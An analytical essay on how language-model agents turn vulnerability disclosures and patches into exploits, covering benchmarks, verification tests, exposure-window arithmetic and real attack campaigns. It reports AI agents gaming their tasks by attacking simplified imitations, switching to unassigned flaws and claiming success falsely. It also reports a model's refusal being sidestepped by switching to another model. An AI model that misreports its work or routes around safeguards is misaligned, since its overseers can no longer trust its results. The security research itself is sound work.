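- The *Verifier* writes a test that releases a secret code word only if the attack has the effect described in the CVE. Another critic then checks that the test would be hard to fool.

One of the flaws let people delete data without permission. The test for it created a set of data, ran the attack without logging in, and then checked the database to see whether the data had been deleted.

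The critics were necessary because the models took shortcuts. When a program was hard to install, a model sometimes wrote a simplified imitation of it and attacked that. In other cases it installed the latest version, which no longer had the flaw. Models also reported success without showing that the attack worked.

To measure what each part of the system contributed, Ullah and colleagues removed it and reran the system on 15 CVEs that the full version could reproduce consistently. Without the critics, the system reproduced 8 of the 15, and the number of false successes rose. Without any feedback between agents, it reproduced 5, and a single agent with the same tools reproduced none.

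The comparison favors the full system because the CVEs were chosen as ones it was certain to do well on. We can also infer little about newer models from the result, because CVE-Genie used OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. GLM 5.3 has since built attacks on whole browsers with only a few simple tools.

The count of 428 is probably too low. The researchers checked 50 of the system's reported successes by hand, and all 50 were correct. They also checked 50 reported failures and found 12 in which the agents had produced a correct exploit that the system wrongly rejected. Of all 413 failures, 198 reached the limit of $5 or 45 minutes on all three runs. An attacker interested in one particular flaw could spend much more money and time on it.

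"Reproduced" covers a wide range of results, though. CVE-Genie did best on flaws that exhaust a computer's time or memory. It succeeded 79% of the time on one such type, where specially written text keeps a program busy searching for patterns. Its success rate was 52% for flaws that let an attacker insert commands into a database query and 46% for cross-site scripting. Many of the 428 results therefore only make a program hang or crash, while others are working exploits that can, for example, delete someone else's data.

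### How much of the record the agents needed

If an advisory already contained a PoC, CVE-Genie's agents only had to get it running and confirm that it worked. Of the 841 CVEs, 49% had no public PoC, and these accounted for 46% of the successes. Those percentages imply that the system reproduced roughly 54% of the CVEs with a PoC and 48% of those without one.

The difference is smaller than one might expect, but it averages over very different flaws. For one class of login flaw, CVE-Genie succeeded every time it had a PoC and only 36% of the time when it didn't. Such attacks often need several steps in the right order, which a PoC shows. Without a PoC, the system reproduced none of the flaws that let an attacker run operating system commands.

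Even when a CVE has no PoC, its patch may include a test that is almost as useful. Ullah and colleagues describe a flaw in sqlparse, a code library that analyses database queries. With the full record, CVE-Genie reproduced the flaw in 5 minutes for $0.27. The researchers then removed the advisory, which contained a PoC. In the patch, the agents found a test that closely resembled the missing PoC, which the developers had added to make sure the flaw stayed fixed. With its help, the agents reproduced the flaw in 9 minutes for $0.67. Xiao and colleagues had withheld this kind of test from their models in the Firefox experiment. A project that leaves the PoC out of its advisory but publishes such a test with the patch therefore withholds very little useful information.

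Finally, the researchers removed the patch too, leaving only the CVE description. The first run failed and the second succeeded. Together they took 20 minutes and cost $4.50. The input that worked was different from the published one, so the agents had designed it themselves. But they had a good start, because one sentence of the description identified the function at fault, the general form of the dangerous input and the resulting error. The agents still had to read the function's code, work out why such an input would cause the error, and find one that did.

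Ullah and colleagues repeated this experiment on the same 15 easy CVEs they had used to test the system's design. The system could reproduce all 15 with full information, 11 without the advisory, 10 without the patch, and 9 from the description alone. The sample is too small to show whether the patch or the advisory matters more. The 60% success rate from descriptions alone may not hold for vulnerabilities in general, because the researchers had picked flaws that were easy for the system.

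They do show that a short description can be enough, at least when the source code is public and the flaw is simple. Most failures without an advisory came from trouble installing the software or checking the result, and fewer from the attack itself. Advisories often list the other components a program needs and the conditions under which the flaw appears. Someone who already runs the software would need less of this help than CVE-Genie did.

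The three systems had different kinds of help and were tested on different kinds of targets, so the differences in their success rates don't simply reflect progress.

| System | Information supplied | Targets | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemFuzz, by You and colleagues | CVE description, developers' notes and patch | 112 Linux kernel flaws | Crash or other visible error | 18 (16%) within 48 hours each |
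| GPT-4 agent, by Fang and colleagues | Description of the flaw, plus web search | 15 flaws, mostly in web software | Researchers judged each attempt | 13 (87%) in five attempts; 1 (7%) without the description |
| CVE-Genie, by Ullah and colleagues | CVE description and any available patch, advisory or PoC | 841 flaws in software with accessible source code | Separate automatic test for each flaw; researchers checked a sample | 428 (51%) in three runs |

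### A flaw found from a rumour

Anil Madhavapeddy tried the same thing with even less text. Willison (2026) introduces him as a Cambridge computer science professor and a core maintainer of the compiler for the OCaml programming language. In August 2026 he received a private report of a path traversal flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web software. This kind of flaw lets a request reach files outside the folder that a web server is supposed to share. The person who reported it had found it with Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models.

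In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes asking an agent to check the affected code for problems in how the library handled file paths, before he had studied the proposed fix in detail. Claude Fable refused because Madhavapeddy lacked the special access that Anthropic requires for such work. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, accepted the task and found several related problems, and the agent wrote an exploit that worked against a test server on his own machine in under a minute. The safeguard stopped a maintainer from using one model to examine his own software, but it would hardly have delayed an attacker willing to use another.

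The hint contained much less than the sentence about sqlparse. It included the kind of flaw and the code to search, but neither a dangerous input nor a description of what would happen. The model found the faulty logic and worked out how to reach it. Madhavapeddy argues that an outsider could get a similar hint from a question on a mailing list or an odd change in a forgotten copy of the code, and that embargoes therefore no longer give maintainers much time.

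The agent had slightly more than a "rumour" to work from, however. Madhavapeddy knew that the flaw was real and where to look for it, while someone who overheard a vague remark might have to search a whole project. Path traversal is also a well-known type of error, with many examples in models' training data. Turning a hint about an unusual flaw in a browser or kernel into an exploit would probably take far more work.

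It is also unclear how much the hint contributed. Fang and colleagues ran their agent with and without a description, but Madhavapeddy didn't repeat the search without the hint. DeepSeek V4 Pro might have found the flaw if he had asked it only to look for security problems. Claude Fable had helped to find it originally, and GLM 5.3 found an unpublished flaw in Firefox without a description. For models this capable, a rumour may be useful mainly because it shows which of many thousands of projects is worth searching.

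Madhavapeddy later posted the fix publicly for other developers to review, which normally takes a few days. About ten minutes afterwards, his website began to receive requests that matched the flaw. He takes this as a sign that automated systems watch public code for security fixes. The timing supports him, but people scan websites for path traversal flaws all the time, so some of the requests may have been a coincidence. If the requests were a response to the fix, they are evidence of attacks built from a patch. The evidence that an exploit can be built from the rumour is still Madhavapeddy's own test.

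Vulnerability reports are also increasing, which gives attackers more text to use and maintainers more work. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. The project received about 20 security reports through the code-hosting site GitHub in its first ten years, then over 40 in a single month. About three-quarters of those 40 contained something that needed attention. GitHub used to assign CVE numbers to the project's advisories in two or three days, but now takes three to four weeks. Craig-Wood has to release fixes before the numbers arrive, so anyone can read a fix while scanners that rely on CVE numbers can't yet warn users.

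## What makes an exploit a working one

Wei You and colleagues counted a crash as a success, while CVE-Genie's agents had to show that an attack had the effect described in the CVE, so their success rates, 16% and 51% respectively, measure different things. Researchers have four main ways to check an exploit: run it against the patched software, hide a secret for it to steal, repeat it on a clean machine, or have a person confirm that it uses the right flaw. Each check accepts some exploits that it should reject, so careful studies combine several.

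### Four tests

The simplest test, part of Brumley and colleagues' definition of an exploit, is to run the same input on the old and patched versions of a program. If both crash, either the patch is incomplete or the input triggered another problem.

A PoC can pass this test and still be useless to an attacker. *Antiproof* (2026) notes that the test may run with privileges no attacker would have, and that the flaw may be too slight to use on its own, for example if it reveals only a single byte of memory. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, the developer defnull describes a report which claimed that attackers could crash a program. Its PoC called an internal function directly and skipped the safeguards that usually surround it. If the maintainer changed that function to handle the bad input, the PoC would pass the test because it would no longer work on the new version, but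 nobody had shown that an outsider could reach the function.

It is also risky to conclude that a crash is harmless. *Security impact ratings considered harmful* (2009) describes a bug in sudo, a Unix program that lets chosen users run commands with extra privileges. The bug, which could make sudo read past the end of its memory and crash, was fixed in February 2001. The security expert Florian Weimer analysed it in detail and called an exploit "highly unlikely", but by November someone had published one that gave full administrator privileges. AI has not removed this difficulty. According to ISRG, the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, vulnerability reports written with language models now usually contain a real bug but often misjudge how severe or exploitable it is.

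Researchers can apply the same comparison to complete exploits. *BountyBench* (2025), a set of security tasks for AI agents, accepts an exploit only if it succeeds on the vulnerable copy of a program and fails on the patched one. This rules out many attacks that use a different flaw, since they would still work on the patched copy. But an exploit that depends on exact positions in memory may fail on the patched copy only because rebuilding the program changed those positions. It would then pass the test even if it used a different flaw.

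Researchers can test whether an exploit does actual harm by hiding a random string where the attacker has no legitimate access and checking whether the exploit returns it. Anthropic's Firefox exploits had to return such a string and also fail on the patched engine. For attacks on databases, *CrossPloit* (Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) plants a row of data and checks whether it appears in the program's response. Attacks that only slow a program down need a different measurement. *PoCGen* (2025), which writes proof-of-concept exploits for JavaScript packages, accepts any that keep a function busy for more than 1.5 seconds. An exploit could therefore pass because the function is slow even on ordinary input. *CrossPloit* avoids this by also timing a harmless input of the same length on the same machine.

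The secret might also leak through a careless test environment, or the attack code might fake the result. *PoCGen* also checks for code that sets the value the test looks for directly, instead of making the vulnerable function set it. A real attack through the wrong flaw is a harder case. Suppose the calendar also lets an invitation attach any file on the computer. An agent told to exploit the long title could steal the secret through an attachment, and the test would count it as a success. *Ulysses* (2026), a system that builds exploits for web software, uses this kind of test, which its developers call "mechanism blind". When the system starts from an advisory, they also require the attacking request to match the part of the program, input type and login conditions given for the CVE.

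An agent may try dozens of things before an attack works, and some of them may change the machine in ways the final attack needs, such as loosening a setting or leaving behind a file. Repeating the attack on a clean machine shows whether it depends on such changes. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that confirmed 12 vulnerabilities in web applications and wrote instructions for repeating each attack. The instructions reproduced the result in 11 cases, so one attack that had worked in the agent's own session could not be repeated from its instructions.

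If the researchers have turned off the operating system's defences on the test machine, the exploit will work on every clean copy of that machine but perhaps on no real user's computer. Repeating the attack once also doesn't show how often it works. Three of the exploits that Brumley and colleagues produced in 2008 took control only after repeated launches.

A person can read the attack and confirm that it uses the stated flaw. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues had two people check every case independently and accepted only those on which both agreed. This review is slow, and even experts are sometimes unsure of the answer. The answer also depends on the question, since a reviewer asked only whether an exploit reaches the flawed code can correctly say yes to an input that just crashes the program.

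### From a crash to control

In principle, an attacker could use the long title to replace the calendar's record of which instruction comes next with the location of other instructions. Modern systems make this difficult by loading the parts of a program at different memory addresses each time it starts, so the attacker doesn't know which location to write. Many programs also keep a secret value next to the record and stop if that value changes. The attacker may therefore need a way to read the calendar's memory before overwriting any of it, which the long title alone doesn't provide.

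Exploit writers use the term "primitive" for each limited ability of this sort, such as reading a few bytes or changing a value at a chosen place. They use one primitive to obtain a stronger one until they can run their own instructions. The PoC shows where to begin, but the finished exploit may look nothing like it.

Early automatic systems ignored most of this. In *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, Sean Heelan describes the method he developed for a master's thesis in 2009. His program followed an input that caused a crash and recorded the logical conditions along the way. It then added a condition describing a successful exploit and used a constraint solver to find an input that met them all. The program thus started with an input that triggers a flaw, which Brumley and colleagues had used a solver to find, and turned it into an attack.

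This worked for simple overflows on systems with few defences. Heelan thought its basic mistake was assuming that a crashing input could become an exploit in one step, when exploit writers usually discard most of that input once they understand the bug. He found the same mistake in every system he knew of, including all those in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which programs attacked and defended software without human help. When he reviewed the field that year, almost every system still handled the same simple type of overflow. He found none that attacked browsers or operating system kernels, or handled randomised memory addresses.

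Brumley's group at Carnegie Mellon University had made a much larger claim. In 2011 it published a system that looked for flaws and wrote exploits for them, and said that practical automatic exploit generation "fundamentally changes the perceived capabilities of attackers". Heelan, who had built a similar system himself, called the paper "incredibly disappointing at best". The system exploited bugs so easy that beginners in his company's training course learned to exploit them within days. He wrote that a tool he could point at Firefox and tell to hack it would be different, but that "we are a long, long way from that". The open problems he listed in 2016 suggest that he was right about the systems of the time. Fifteen years after the paper, Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3 roughly the task he had described, and the model succeeded.

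For his doctorate, Heelan divided exploit writing into stages. A program could solve some of them by trying many inputs and keeping those that brought it closer to its goal, while a person handled the rest. The program could also postpone the hardest stage, arranging objects in memory. When an exploit needed two objects to be adjacent, his system first assumed they were, checked whether the rest of the attack would work, and only then searched for a way to arrange them. He tested the system on ten flaws in the PHP and Python interpreters. He expected future systems to combine this kind of search with human help.

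Language models soon needed much less help. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, published in January 2026, Heelan reported giving agents a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. He set six tasks with different goals and defences, and in some he forbade the agents to rely on fixed memory addresses. The agents wrote over 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 completed all six tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 completed four. The hardest task took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50, or about $150 counting the other attempts Heelan ran alongside it.

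Heelan thinks exploit writing suits AI agents partly because a program can check the result. In one task, QuickJS could not open network connections, so his test waited for a connection that only a successful exploit could cause. An agent with a fast and accurate test can keep trying without asking anyone whether it has succeeded, so the tests that researchers need to measure exploits also help produce them.

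He warned that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the engines in Chrome and Firefox, and that the agents used known gaps in the defences instead of finding new ones. But human exploit writers usually rely on known gaps too. The experiment supports his claim that money, more than skilled staff, will limit how many exploits a group can write, at least for targets of this size.

### ExploitGym

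Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested the step from PoC to exploit on a much larger scale in *ExploitGym*. They collected 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine used by Chrome, and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, an agent received the source code, a description and a PoC, but not the patch. It had two hours and one attempt to run code with privileges it shouldn't have. Wang and colleagues turned off the standard defences for the main test, and had the AI companies' safety filters disabled to measure what the models could do.

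The researchers combined several of the tests described above. The agent developed its exploit on one machine and had to use it on another, where a random secret was stored out of reach. The agent could reset that target to a clean state between attempts. When the agent returned the secret, a language model read the whole attack and judged whether the agent had used the stated flaw. The table shows how many of the 898 secrets each model obtained, how many it obtained through the stated flaw, and how many of those successes it could repeat with the defences on.

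| Model | Secrets obtained | Through the stated flaw | Repeated with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Standard defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and over 80% of GPT-5.5's. Four of the seven models succeeded only without these defences. The exploits that got past them included 11 in the Linux kernel from the two leading models. The researchers repeated only the tasks that a model had already completed, so the last column may miss a few flaws that the model would have exploited on another try.

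Mythos Preview stole 69 secrets through a flaw other than the one it was given, and GPT-5.5 stole 90 that way. Wang and colleagues report that, most often, an agent found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the stated one and switched to it. In rarer cases, it concluded that the stated flaw could not be exploited and searched the program for another. Some agents searched by reading the source code, and a few ran their own fuzzers.

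Which flaw the agent exploits matters a good deal for judging how much a disclosure helps attackers, even if an attacker who only wants to get in doesn't care. An agent that exploits a different flaw from the one disclosed has used the description only to choose a target, or perhaps a part of the code to read. The same problem arose with Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox, some of which also relied on an unpublished flaw.

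The counts depend on the language models that acted as judges. To check the judges, two of the researchers independently examined 59 attacks and settled their disagreements, leaving out one that both were unsure about. A judge based on GPT-5.5 matched the human verdict on all of the other 58. One based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched it on 56. Of the 28 attacks that should have failed, it wrongly accepted two (about 7%), both of which used an unrelated flaw. The experiments on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic helped to run, relied on the Claude judge alone. If it made mistakes at the same rate there, the true count would be about 152 instead of 157. The sample is small, but an error of this size wouldn't change the ranking.

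The failures are harder to interpret than the successes. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody has a complete list of those that can be. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging a flaw unexploitable, which may explain why Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons. More time helped Mythos Preview, the strongest model, which exploited 204 flaws in a separate run with a six-hour limit. In the same run, Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about half an hour and ended with 16.

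In May, the models together exploited 239 of the 898 flaws, or 27%, across all runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has since scored 48.5% on the benchmark. If OpenAI used all 898 flaws, its model exploited over 430 of them, so a large share of the flaws that no model exploited in May were exploitable. OpenAI may have allowed more time or more attempts, which would make the results less directly comparable.

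Ordinary customers could not have got these results from GPT-5.5. When the researchers turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked 88% of the attempts before the agent used any tools, and the rest made no progress towards an exploit.

### How false successes change a success rate

The ExploitGym figures show how much a result can depend on the test. If the researchers had stopped at the secret, they would have reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 210 of 898 flaws, or 23.4%. Of those 210 successes, 90 used the wrong flaw, a share of 42.9%. The corrected rate is

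23.4% × (1 − 0.429) = 13.4%.

For Mythos Preview, the same correction reduces 25.2% to 17.5%.

Applying either correction to other studies would require further evidence. Even within ExploitGym, where every model faced the same targets and test, the share of secrets stolen through the wrong flaw ranged from 17% for GPT-5.4 to 64% for GLM-5.1. The share depends on the model, how many other flaws the software has, and what else the researchers check.

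AXE's results might need some correction, because its success tests check for effects such as a changed database or a stolen file and don't establish which flaw caused them. Sajadi and colleagues reported 12 successes on 40 vulnerabilities, or 30%. If the same share of those successes exploited the wrong flaw as with GPT-5.4, 10 would remain, and with GPT-5.5's share, 7 would. AXE's agents may have exploited the wrong flaw less often than those models, or more often, because they started with the type of flaw and its location in the code, and they attacked web applications instead of programs with memory errors.

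The correction doesn't fit CVE-Genie, whose developers checked 50 reported successes by hand and found no mistakes. If even 6% of the system's successes had been false, a random sample of 50 would have contained at least one false success about 95% of the time. Anthropic's Firefox exploits had to fail on the patched engine, which would have exposed most attacks through other flaws. Fang and colleagues judged each attempt by the GPT-4 agent they tested, so any errors would be errors of human judgement, which ExploitGym does not estimate.

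### When the report leaves something out

Someone who wants to build an exploit from a public report first has to reproduce the flaw, and many reports lack the information needed to do so. In 2018, Mu, Cuevas and colleagues, in *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, measured how often this happens. Five experienced analysts spent 3,600 hours trying to trigger 368 memory flaws in Linux software, 291 of them with CVE numbers. (The 43 people sometimes credited with the work were security professionals who answered a survey.)

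The analysts had to follow the reports rather than rely on their own ingenuity. They could fill certain gaps with standard assumptions, such as using a Linux system from about the year of the report. If a report did not name the vulnerable version, they counted the attempt as a failure. The results therefore reflect the quality of the reports more than the skill of the analysts.

Using a single report per flaw from a popular security forum, the analysts reproduced 4.5% to 43.8% of the flaws, depending on the forum. They then collected all the documents they could find through links in the CVE records, nearly 4,700 in total. Even with these documents, 95.1% of the flaws lacked at least one piece of information that a complete report should contain, and the analysts could reproduce only 54.9% of them.

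More than 87% of the reports omitted how to install or configure the software, and 22.8% omitted the operating system, but an expert can usually guess both. The more serious omissions were the PoC itself, missing in 11.7% of cases, and an explanation of how to use it to trigger the flaw, missing in 26.4%.

Mu and colleagues then dropped the restrictions and let the analysts debug the failures by hand. The analysts tried unusual settings first and borrowed hints from reports of similar flaws. The share of flaws they could reproduce rose to 95.9%. That included about 150 flaws that the public reports had not described well enough, so the gaps in those reports had delayed the analysts but rarely stopped them.

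Agents can now do much of the same guessing. AXE gave its agents the source code and the type and location of each flaw, but no advisory, patch or PoC. They exploited 30% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 10% for earlier systems that were given none of this information. A single agent with the same information managed 17.5%, so part of the improvement came from AXE's design, which divides the work among several agents.

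AI-generated exploit pages now flood GitHub whenever a vulnerability attracts attention, according to the security firm VulnCheck. Many of them only repeat the CVE description at greater length. Anyone who counts these pages will overestimate how many working exploits are public. A defender who tests a system with an exploit that doesn't work may also wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

### Other versions of the same software

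Even a good PoC may work on only some of the vulnerable versions. Security scanners look up the affected versions in a public database and treat any version outside the listed range as safe. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues tested that assumption on web software written in Python. For each flaw, they took a PoC that worked on a listed version and tried to adapt it to the five releases just before the earliest listed one.

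Researchers found 149 vulnerable versions, spread over 45 CVEs, that none of four major databases listed. The original proof of concept (PoC) worked unchanged on only 22 of them. The other 127 (85%) required a different input, changes to the attack code or repairs to the old software's environment, so running the published PoC on each version would have missed them.

One of the flaws makes Django, a widely used framework for building websites, spend far too long processing certain text. Version 4.0 wasn't listed as affected, but it had a similar weakness in another part of the same routine. The version seemed safe because the published PoC finished in 0.006 seconds, but the code it targeted didn't exist yet in 4.0. A new input that triggered the other weakness took over seven seconds to process.

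It is debatable whether this is the same vulnerability or a close relative. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues count it as the same because applying the official patch to version 4.0 removes the slowdown. This standard is looser than requiring both attacks to use the same lines of code, but it is sensible for defenders, who need to know whether the fix would help them.

The researchers then gave the 127 adaptation tasks to nine language models, each in two agent programs. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 74 successes (58.3%). An older technique that could only vary the input completed 11. The agents had the most trouble when they needed a new route to the flaw, as in the Django example, and none completed more than 37.9% of those cases.

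Opus 4.6 exploited fewer than 2% of the flaws in ExploitGym. It did far better here because it started from a working attack on web software and often only had to reproduce an effect such as a slowdown or a leaked database row. Stronger models have appeared since, so an attacker could probably do better than 58.3% now.

For one combination of model and agent program, Nguyen-Huu and colleagues withheld the original PoC and the description of its environment but still supplied the advisory, the patch and the source code. The success rate fell from 50.4% to 15.0%. They removed the two items together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the PoC contributed by itself. Still, it suggests that a PoC published for one version can help an attacker exploit other versions that its author never tested.

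Maintainers no longer support many of those other versions. Django's developers had stopped maintaining version 4.0 before anyone disclosed the flaw, and they don't assess unsupported versions. Websites that still run 4.0 receive no patch, and scanners that rely on the listed versions won't warn the websites' owners.

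## The time between disclosure and attack

In 2026, Mandiant, the security firm owned by Google, published an estimated time to exploit of minus 7 days, while VulnCheck published an estimate of 80 days. Both can be right because the firms count different flaws and measure from different events. But neither figure measures how long an attacker needs to turn a patch or advisory into an exploit, which is the step that language models have made faster.

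### What the published figures measure

Disclosure can mean the patch, the advisory or the CVE record, and these can appear on different days. Mandiant counts from the patch. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), an essay on a personal website, collects the firm's results: 63 days for 2018–19, 44 for 2020, 32 for 2021–22, 5 for 2023, minus 1 for 2024 and an estimated minus 7 for 2025. A negative number means attackers were using the flaw before a patch existed.

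The result can only fall below zero if the calculation includes zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. These seem to make up most of Google's data. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days disclosed in 2025. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) gives Google's total for all flaws disclosed and exploited that year as 127. If both counts used the same method, about 71% of the exploited flaws were zero-days.

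Attackers who use a zero-day don't learn about the flaw from its patch. More zero-day attacks would therefore lower Mandiant's figure even if attackers took just as long to turn a patch into an exploit. This makes the figure of minus 7 days poor evidence of how fast attackers can work from a patch, though it does reflect how often attacks begin before defenders have one.

It also matters whether Mandiant's figures are means or medians. The essay calls them medians, but CybelAngel's *Time to Exploit Has Collapsed to 5 Days*, a security company's blog post, describes the 2023 figure as an average over 138 exploited flaws. If attackers exploit two flaws 90 and 10 days before their patches, and three others 2, 5 and 58 days after, the mean is minus 7 days but the median is plus 2. In Google's data for 2025, the median would probably be negative as well, since well over half of the flaws were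 zero-days.

*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added nearly 500 flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Across all of them, the median time from CVE publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had exploited 23.4% of the flaws on or before the day the CVE was published, down from 28.9% in 2025.

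VulnCheck's list is also much longer than Google's, which had 141 flaws for January to August. Google counted flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in those eight months. VulnCheck's list appears to include older flaws that attackers began exploiting only recently, which would explain some of the difference in length and raise the median.

Researchers also have to decide whether the time to exploit ends when someone has a working exploit, when an attacker first tries one, or when an attack first succeeds. They can date these events only if somebody notices them. Charrier and colleagues point out that their counts cover only attacks that defenders detected and disclosed, and that most routers and similar devices can't run the security software that would reveal an attack. Even in a well-studied case, the date of the first attack can be uncertain. The researchers date the first attacks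 on a flaw in Oracle's business software to 9 August 2025, weeks before the patch, but they also found suspicious activity from 10 July. If that was the same attacker using the same flaw, exploitation began 30 days earlier.

### A model of the exposure window

A simple model illustrates why faster exploit writing matters even if these averages don't measure it well. The model has one attacker, one group of users and an exact date for every event.

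Day 0 is the day someone tells the maker about a flaw. A public description, such as an advisory or a patch, appears on day d, and attackers need another a days to turn it into a working exploit. Somebody who hasn't seen the description finds the flaw independently and has an exploit on day r. The fix reaches users on day p. Attackers therefore have an exploit from day d + a or day r, whichever is earlier, and

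exposure window = max(0, p − min(d + a, r)).

The "max" keeps the window from going below zero. Users who have the fix before attackers have the exploit are never exposed.

Suppose the description is public from the start (d = 0), the fix reaches users on day 19 (the median wait for the Firefox fixes), and nobody finds the flaw independently until day 60. If attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, they finish 11 days after the fix and the window is zero. If they need one hour (a = 1/24 of a day), the window is 18 days and 23 hours.

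| Description appears (d) | Attackers need (a) | Independent finder (r) | Fix reaches users (p) | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 30 days | Day 60 | Day 19 | 0 |
| Day 0 | 1 hour | Day 60 | Day 19 | 18.96 days |
| Day 12 | 1 hour | Day 60 | Day 19 | 6.96 days |
| Day 19 | 1 hour | Day 60 | Day 19 | 0 |
| Day 19 | 1 hour | Day 5 | Day 19 | 14 days |

When attackers needed a month to write an exploit, the maker could publish on day 0 without exposing users. When they need an hour, each day earlier that the maker publishes adds a day of exposure. As a falls toward zero, the window becomes p − d, as long as nobody else finds the flaw. The difficulty of writing an exploit then no longer protects users, and for a given p, only publishing later shortens the window.

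The last row of the table shows that if someone else finds the flaw on day 5, the maker's silence until day 19 doesn't help users and may leave them unaware that they are at risk. Better AI models probably make an early r more likely, since GLM 5.3 found the same unpublished flaw in Firefox on every attempt. If attackers are already using a zero-day, r is negative and the window is longer than p.

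A software maker also can't usually put off describing a flaw until everyone has the fix, because the patch itself reveals the flaw and users can't install it before it is released. If attackers could turn a Windows patch into an exploit instantly, the slowest tenth of devices on Windows Autopatch would typically be exposed for a week or more, even if Microsoft published nothing in advance. *The find-fix asymmetry* cites figures from the security firm Edgescan that put the time to fix serious flaws in web applications at about 48 to 76 days, with little change over the years. Getting fixes to users sooner would shorten the time they are exposed, just as publishing later would, but many organisations would have to change how they work.

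### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that organisations use to manage and charge for printing. In late August 2026, attackers combined two flaws in the software that the company had not yet disclosed. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that the security firm Huntress and other researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. A much larger wave of attacks began four days after disclosure.

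GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes that wave. GreyNoise, which runs a network of decoy systems to attract and study attackers, had been tracking the attacker's server since early July. On 31 August the attacker, who was probably Russian-speaking, used AI to develop exploits and test them in a private lab containing the vulnerable software, while compiling lists of targets from a service that scans the internet. The campaign then compromised 440 PaperCut installations in 48 countries, including those of 11 organisations within 26 seconds. The victims totalled 395 organisations, according to Markovic's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026). Riley reports that in one case the attacker gained administrator control of the victim's network within minutes.

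The time to exploit for these flaws is negative if measured to the first attack, one day if measured to the researchers' exploits, and four days if measured to the mass campaign. Four days isn't exceptionally fast. In 2008, Errata Security already expected exploits within a day of any major patch. Greig reports that in February 2026, one group of attackers was exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's software within four days of disclosure, and five more groups had started by the seventh day. An AI agent had discovered that flaw, but this doesn't show that AI wrote the attackers' exploits.

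The evidence for PaperCut is better, because GreyNoise observed the attacker's own work. It is less clear how much the attacker depended on the public description, since they could also have learned from exploits that other attackers and researchers already had. The attacker prepared the exploit and the targets in parallel, and so could start the attack almost as soon as the exploit worked.

### The PHP flaws

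In October 2026, attackers tried to exploit two flaws in PHP, a programming language used to build websites, before anyone had published a description of them. EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) reports that the flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The maintainers released fixes on 21 October. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier, but couldn't determine whether it would have worked on real systems.

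Reports over the following days conflicted on whether exploitation had begun. On 22 October, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reported that analysts were now seeing large-scale exploitation. A day later, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) quoted dozens of experts who said that none of the attempts had succeeded. They thought that most of the published PoCs worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security firm Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the report. Google's John Hultquist had no confirmed case either, but warned that limited exploitation might already have begun.

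Hultquist's caution was justified. Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that by 28 October attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in a campaign against targets in four countries and had entered a network linked to the US government. SC Media UK's headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, describes the situation well.

The time to exploit was minus four days if attempts count, but the first confirmed successes came to light about a week after the fixes. Someone looking for an effect of AI could cite either number, but the early attempt can't have come from the published patch. The attacker may have found the flaws independently or heard about them from someone who knew. In the model, this is an early r, and publishing later would not have prevented it.

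### An attacker's tool that reads patches

Google has found the most direct evidence that criminals turn patches into exploits automatically. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, reports that attackers used language models to find and exploit vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time", as Google put it (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). In the previous edition, two months earlier, Google had not yet seen a fully automated attack system used against real targets.

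The evidence came from a server that an attacker had left exposed to the internet. The server held a system called exploit_agent, which was connected to several language models, including leading commercial models and others running locally. According to Riley, the system continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When it identifies a likely flaw, it drafts an exploit and runs it automatically. This automates patch diffing, so no analyst has to notice an interesting patch or examine it.

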